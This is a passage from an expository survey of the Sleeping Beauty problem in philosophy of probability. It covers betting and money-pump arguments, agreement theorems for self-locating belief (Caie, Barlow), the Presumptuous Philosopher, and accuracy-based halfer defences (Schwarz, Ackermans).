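Other writers use such an outsider to argue against the halfer. In *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024), an outsider called Prince Probability may or may not meet Beauty, and he lowers his credence in heads to 1/3 if he finds her awake. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) requires only that observers agree when they meet and share their thoughts, and the Prince does agree with a thirder Beauty.

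### Betting on the Waker

Conitzer says it would be trivial to turn Pittard's disagreeing women into a "money pump" by making a sure profit from the difference between their credences. He contrasts them with a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which two people each believe that they alone have present experiences. Anyone who knows which woman the experimenters picked can settle a bet about the Waker, but nobody could settle a bet between Hare's two people from a neutral standpoint.

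Suppose A and B each stake a dollar, at even odds, on the other being the Waker. A's credence that B is the Waker is 3/4, so she expects to gain 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $1, or 50 cents. B expects to gain the same amount, although one of them must lose.

But if A is the Waker, she will make this bet at all three of her awakenings and lose every time. If she counts all the night's bets, her expected gain is 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $3, which is zero, so she has no reason to accept even odds. The extra bets offset her confidence, much as they did for Bostrom's bookie.

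The odds a person should accept can therefore differ from her credence when the number of bets depends on the fact she is betting on. In Winkler's example from the original problem, Beauty can agree at each awakening to lose $3 if the coin fell heads and gain $2 if it fell tails. A halfer who considers only the present bet expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. If she remembers that she would win twice after tails, she expects to gain 50 cents and accepts, as a thirder would. Winkler comments that Beauty can work out her best strategy for the whole experiment whatever her credences, but that her credences "ought to be reliable guides".

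Whether she counts the other bets also depends on her theory of rational choice. An evidential decision theorist can consider that she will probably choose the same way at every awakening. A causal decision theorist considers only what her present choice causes, so in Four Beauties she expects to gain 50 cents and takes the bet. A bookmaker could then sell each woman, at every meeting, a 70-cent ticket that pays a dollar if her partner is the Waker. Each meeting would bring in $1.40 and cost $1, for a guaranteed profit of $1.20 a night.

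Even two halfers who count every bet will lose money between them if the bookmaker sells tickets at only one of the three meetings, picked at random. (This illustration is not Conitzer's.) Each of A's awakenings has a one-in-three chance of being at that meeting, whether or not she is the Waker. She therefore learns nothing about who the Waker is from being offered a ticket, and she remains 75% confident that it is her partner. This is also the only ticket she can buy that night, so she has no other bets to count. She pays 70 cents for a ticket that she values at 75, her partner does the same, and the bookmaker is certain to make 40 cents.

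Before going to sleep, A could have seen that buying was a bad plan. She is sure to get the offer if she is the Waker but has only a one in three chance of it otherwise, so the plan loses her an average of 10 cents a night. She can avoid this loss by resolving in advance to refuse, but she would then be acting against her own credence when the offer came. A thirder values the ticket at 50 cents and has no such conflict.

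## What theorems show about shared information

The two halfers in Pittard's case still disagree after telling each other everything, which might seem to contradict a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Under the theorem, two people who start from the same probabilities must agree about a fact if they have common knowledge of each other's credences in it, meaning that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Katja Grace, in *Agreement on anthropics*, saw no apparent reason why the theorem should not cover credences based on indexical evidence, but Michael Caie showed in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief* (2016) that Aumann's theorem and a related one both fail for people who have beliefs about who or where they are.

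Despite that failure, rational people might still be able to adopt a way of reasoning that guarantees agreement. In *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief* (*Journal of Philosophical Logic*, March 2017), Caie worked out what they would have to give up to do so.

### People with nothing left to tell each other

Caie calls people "epistemic confidants" if they already know what they would know after pooling their information perfectly. His exact definition requires common knowledge of what each of them knows, and common knowledge that each is fully aware of what she does and doesn't know. Confidants can still differ in their indexical knowledge. If Ann and Beth are confidants, Beth knows that Ann knows "I am Ann", but Beth can't know "I am Ann" herself, because she isn't Ann.

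His principle of Permissible Agreement holds that at least one rational way of updating guarantees that any confidants who use it will have the same credence in every non-indexical fact. This is a modest demand, since there may be other rational ways of updating that let confidants disagree. He derives it from two premises:

- Confidants' evidence gives them equal support for any non-indexical fact. Evidence for such a fact is a consideration that counts in its favour, and people should in principle be able to pass it on.
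- At least one rational way of updating gives people the same credence in a fact whenever their evidence supports it equally.

If people had only non-indexical beliefs, confidants would know exactly the same things, so they could satisfy the principle just by starting from the same probabilities and updating them in the ordinary way. Indexical beliefs make their knowledge differ, but Caie proves that some set of starting probabilities still guarantees agreement. However, the usual theories recommend other starting probabilities.

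### Esme, her duplicate and Adam

In Caie's main example, Esme goes to sleep on Sunday in a red room and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they also put a perfect duplicate of her in a blue room and wake both. Anyone who wakes keeps her eyes shut at first, so she doesn't know whether she is Esme or the duplicate until she opens them and sees the colour of the room. Adam sits awake in a third room and learns nothing about the coin. He and Esme can predict each other's states of mind perfectly, so they count as confidants before and after she opens her eyes.

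The case has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with the duplicate in place of the Tuesday awakening and the sight of the red room in place of the news that it is Monday. It separates two kinds of halfer. Lewisian halfers, who follow David Lewis, update in the ordinary way on learning who or when they are. This rules out one of the tails possibilities, so their credence in heads rises to 2/3. Double halfers stay at 1/2. The credences in heads are:

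| View | Esme, eyes shut | Esme, after seeing red | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Esme disagrees with Adam while her eyes are shut if she is a thirder, and once she opens them if she is a Lewisian halfer. If rationality requires one of these views, no rational way of updating can guarantee agreement, and Permissible Agreement is false.

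It also conflicts with a principle of indifference under which a person's starting probabilities should not favour being one person over another in the same possible world. Suppose each person in the heads world gets a starting probability of x, and each person in the tails world gets y. With her eyes shut, Esme has one heads possibility and two tails possibilities, so her credence in tails is 2y/(x + 2y). Adam has one of each, so his is y/(x + y). The two are equal only if x or y is zero. (Caie gives this algebra for three unnamed people, but it carries over to Esme and Adam.)

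Double halfers can avoid this result, but only with unusual starting probabilities. To agree with Adam while her eyes are shut, Esme must give "I am Esme and the coin fell heads" as much starting probability as the two tails possibilities together. To agree with him afterwards, she must give it only as much as "I am Esme and the coin fell tails". Caie points out that these possibilities are about different moments, which a single set of starting probabilities can weight differently. He leaves open whether this captures everything a double halfer wants.

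### Two ways out

A thirder could deny that Esme and Adam are confidants while her eyes are shut. Adam knows what Esme knows, but he doesn't know whether the duplicate exists. Esme can't rule out that she is the duplicate, so she can't be sure that Adam knows what she knows. Prompted by a suggestion from Harvey Lederman, Caie therefore considers a stricter definition, under which each confidant must know that the others know her state of mind. This would rescue thirders and the indifference principle but not Lewisian halfers, because on their view Esme already knows who she is when she disagrees with Adam.

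Caie rejects the stricter definition using a case in which Esme and Adam talk through earbuds. Esme's eyes are still shut, and a computer relays what each says in an automated voice. If the duplicate exists, she says exactly what Esme says, and Adam hears one voice. They continue until neither has anything new to tell the other. Esme still doesn't know who she is, so under the stricter definition they are not confidants. Supporters of that definition would have to say that Esme and Adam failed to share their evidence about the coin by talking, which Caie finds implausible.

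The computer hides from Adam how many people he is talking to, so he is in much the same position as Bostrom's bookie when she bets against the whole group. Suppose he sells everyone on the line a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin fell tails. At a price of q dollars, he keeps q after heads, when he sells one ticket, and loses 2 − 2q after tails, when he sells two. He breaks even on average at 67 cents, which is what the ticket is worth to a thirder Esme. So although a thirder Esme still disagrees with Adam after they talk, the disagreement gives them no reason to bet.

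A Lewisian halfer who has seen the red room does have a reason to bet. That room contains one person however the coin fell, so Adam sells her one ticket either way. She will happily pay 60 cents for a ticket on heads that he values at 50, and over many rounds she would lose an average of 10 cents. (Neither bet is Caie's.)

The other option is to reject the premise that equal evidence permits equal credences, and to choose credences for their accuracy instead. Suppose everyone in Esme's state of mind adopts the same credence y in heads, and the penalty for inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. When Esme's eyes are shut, the average penalty over her three possibilities is [(1 − y)² + y² + y²]/3, which is smallest when y is 1/3. The same calculation for Adam's two possibilities gives 1/2. Esme and Adam therefore disagree if they follow the most accurate policy, even if their evidence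 supports heads equally.

Caie would rather give up this accuracy rule than the link between credence and evidence, though he doesn't argue for the preference at length. The rule is unlikely to persuade a halfer, because it gives Esme's three possibilities equal weight, which halfers deny they have. It also doesn't help Lewisian halfers after Esme opens her eyes, when it recommends 1/2 to both her and Adam.

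### Barlow's telephone call

Barlow, in a paper that he first circulated in 2024 and revised in September 2025, starts by assuming a kind of agreement and derives the credences that follow from it. Chance decides which of a number of cells will have occupants. The occupants are identical observers, and the cell labels are on the outside, where they can't see them. An outsider who exists whatever happens can telephone any cell. Apart from a technical condition about events of zero probability, Barlow considers three principles:

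- **Indifference.** An observer who knows exactly which cells have occupants, and nothing more, should think herself equally likely to be in each of them.
- **Equivalent Information.** An observer who knows that she is in a particular cell should have the same credences in non-indexical facts as an outsider who knows that this cell has an occupant.
- **The Principal Principle.** An observer who has just woken should give non-indexical facts their objective probabilities, on the condition that at least one observer exists.

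The telephone example motivates Equivalent Information. The outsider decides in advance to call a certain cell, and the observers know which one. If somebody answers, the outsider learns that the cell has an occupant, and the observer who answers learns that she is in it. Neither can add anything to what the other knows, so Barlow thinks they should agree.

In Sleeping Beauty the cells are Monday and Tuesday. Let a be Beauty's credence that the coin fell heads and it is Monday, and b her credence that it fell tails and it is Monday. Tails and Tuesday gets the remaining 1 − a − b. Indifference makes the two tails possibilities equal, so a + 2b = 1. Equivalent Information gives a = b, because Beauty wakes on Monday in either case and an outsider who reaches her then learns nothing about the coin. The Principal Principle gives a = 1/2. Any two of these equations determine the answer and contradict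 the third:

| Principles kept | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference and Equivalent Information | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Indifference and the Principal Principle | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Equivalent Information and the Principal Principle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The top row gives the thirder's answer, and the middle row gives the Lewisian halfer's. In the bottom row, Beauty is certain that it is Monday. Barlow argues that double halfers seem committed to this certainty if they use ordinary conditional probability, although most of them don't want it.

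He proves that all three principles can hold only if every outcome that contains observers contains the same number of them. Leslie's case of the hundred women meets this condition, but Bostrom's bookie case doesn't.

Without the Principal Principle, the other two lead to a single rule for the probability of any non-indexical fact F:

P(F) = E(1_F X) / E(X)

Here X is the number of observers, E is an average over the objective probabilities, and 1_F equals 1 if F is true and 0 if it is false. For heads in Sleeping Beauty, the numerator is 1/2 × 1 and the denominator is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2, which gives 1/3. The rule multiplies the probability of each outcome by its number of observers, as SIA does. Keeping the Principal Principle and Indifference instead leads naturally to the halfer rule, which divides each outcome's objective probability equally among its observers.

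The proof depends on cells that have occupants in more than one outcome, such as Monday in Sleeping Beauty, because we can use Equivalent Information to compare outcomes that share a cell. As an illustration, suppose instead that heads puts one person in cell 1 and tails puts two people in cells 2 and 3. Anyone who learns that a particular cell has an occupant then knows how the coin fell. The outsider and the person who answers will agree whatever her credence was before the call, so these principles no longer favour the thirder. Barlow restricts his uniqueness theorem to cases in which shared cells link the outcomes, and he says every example he has seen in the literature is of this kind.

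Equivalent Information is a premise of the theorem, and Barlow notes that Pittard and others reject similar principles. Barlow supports the premise with a second theorem, about experiments in which the awakenings happen on successive days. There, Equivalent Information amounts to requiring an observer who knows what day it is to give future chance events their objective probabilities. A Lewisian halfer violates this requirement, because when she learns that it is Monday she gives heads a probability of 2/3, even if the experimenters won't toss the fair coin until that evening.

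### Knowing which room one is in

Barlow's thirder always agrees with the caller, while Caie's thirder sometimes disagrees with Adam. The cases differ because the woman who answers Barlow's telephone knows which cell she is in, while Esme, with her eyes shut, doesn't know which room she is in. Adam's line reaches everyone who is awake, so Esme can't work out her location from being on it.

When Esme opens her eyes, she is in the same position as the woman on the telephone. She knows she is in the red room, and Adam knows that the red room has an occupant. Equivalent Information now applies, and a thirder Esme agrees with him at 1/2. A Lewisian halfer starts to disagree with him at this same moment.

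The two results are therefore compatible. Barlow's principle guarantees agreement between an observer who knows her location and an outsider who knows that someone is there. Caie asks for agreement even when one of the confidants doesn't know where she is, and thirders can't meet that requirement.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The main objection to the thirder rule is the one that Bostrom raised against SIA with his presumptuous philosopher example. In Barlow's version, a fair coin determines whether the universe has N observers or a much larger number M, and a thirder gives the smaller universe a probability of N/(M + N). If M is a trillion times N, a thirder would still consider the larger universe a million times as likely even after physicists found evidence that favoured the smaller one by a million to one. Barlow adds that, with some plausible extensions, thirder reasoning makes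 people certain that the universe is infinite before they have observed anything.

If a telephone call tells the thirder that her cell is occupied in both universes, her credence in the smaller universe rises to 1/2, which matches the caller's. A halfer who gets the same call goes from 1/2 to near certainty that the universe is small, as in the Doomsday argument, and so disagrees with the caller. The thirder's agreement with the caller doesn't make her initial confidence in the larger universe any easier to accept, and cosmologists have no equivalent of a cell number to look up.

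Barlow considers the halfer's problems "more immediate and fundamental". In another of his examples, a universe has two zones with equal numbers of planets, and a coin toss determines how common life is in the far zone. Suppose that 1% of planets in the near zone have life, and that the figure for the far zone is either 1% or 50%. A halfer who learns only that she lives in the near zone should become about 96% confident that life is rare in the far one. A thirder who learns this gives each possibility 50%. (The percentages are illustrative.)

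### A halfer's defence from memory loss

*Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) defends the Lewisian halfer's credences while granting that Beauty's evidence supports 1/3. Schwarz treats her as a reasoner who may lose information, and asks which way of updating she should choose on Sunday to make her later beliefs as accurate as possible. If the coin lands tails, she will hold the same credence on two occasions. Adding up its accuracy on both occasions favours 1/3, while averaging favours 1/2.

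Schwarz uses a story about Fred, who lives on a planet called Sunday, to argue for averaging accuracies instead of adding them. While Fred sleeps, a machine will destroy his body and recreate it on a moon called Monday, and if a fair coin lands tails, it will make another copy on a second moon, Tuesday. If accuracies are added, Fred should wake up 2/3 confident of tails. By the same reasoning, people should grow steadily more confident of any theory on which they frequently split into several copies, even if they never receive relevant evidence, and Schwarz thinks this is wrong.

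Schwarz rejects the view that credences should always match present evidence. If he is right, Esme and Adam could have evidence that supports heads equally and still rightly differ, because she faced duplication and he did not. His defence gives halfers a response similar to the one that Caie's accuracy rule gave only to thirders.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, objects that the defence depends on an unusual version of the story. In Schwarz's version, Beauty loses her memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails, but in Elga's and Lewis's versions she loses it either way. In those versions, if the coin lands heads, she also wakes on Wednesday with beliefs that come directly from Sunday's choice, and these enter the average. Schwarz's rule then gives heads a probability of 1/3 in Lewis's version and 3/7 in Elga's. Ackermans also describes a version in which tails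 leads to a million awakenings, and Beauty immediately learns the date on all of them except the first two. On those two, the rule makes her 99.9998% confident of heads.

Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart, which restores a credence of 1/2 in every version. But if Beauty also cares how accurate she will be after hearing that it is Monday, and gives that accuracy equal weight, her best credence on waking is about 0.42.

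He also has an argument against Lewisian halfers that doesn't involve accuracy. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, before the experimenters wake her or leave her asleep. While dreaming, she has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2. Some of that 1/2 must go to the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. Waking rules out that possibility, so her credence in heads falls below 1/2. If she considered the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, it falls to (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2), or 1/3.

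A halfer can reply that a Beauty who doesn't dream is in a different situation. But as Ackermans points out, the dream gives Beauty no evidence about the coin, so the reply requires credences to depend on something other than evidence. Schwarz already accepts this, but a halfer who says only that Beauty has learned nothing new since Sunday has no obvious reason to accept it. The argument doesn't count against double halfers.

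### Disagreement without a mistake

In *Against Self-Location*, Emily Adlam questions whether this kind of disagreement shows that anything has gone wrong. She is responding to David Builes, who defends indifference between locations by imagining a person with an exact twin elsewhere. The twins have the same evidence, so if one is more confident of being in one place than the other, her twin will favour the same place, and they will disagree about who is where. Adlam replies that this is a problem only if there is a uniquely rational way to assign credences about location. If people may assign them as they like, a difference between two people doesn't show that either is wrong.

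She also objects to Bostrom's retelling of the bookie case with brains. Once he identifies Alpha by its recent states, anyone can ask whether that brain is the bookie, so the question is no longer purely about which observer one is. *Against Self-Location* limits its main thesis to pure uncertainty about location, where all the candidates exist in the same possible world, and sets aside mixed cases such as Sleeping Beauty.

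Adlam's thesis gives little support to disagreement about the coin itself. *Against Self-Location* allows that people who are also unsure which world they are in may have a rationally compelling way to divide their credence among the worlds. They are free only in how they divide each world's share among its occupants. If Esme has to give tails 1/2 while her eyes are shut, she can split that half between herself and the duplicate however she likes, but this freedom doesn't let her disagree with Adam about how the coin fell. In a footnote, Adlam suggests that her thesis favours the double halfers, who agree with Adam throughout.
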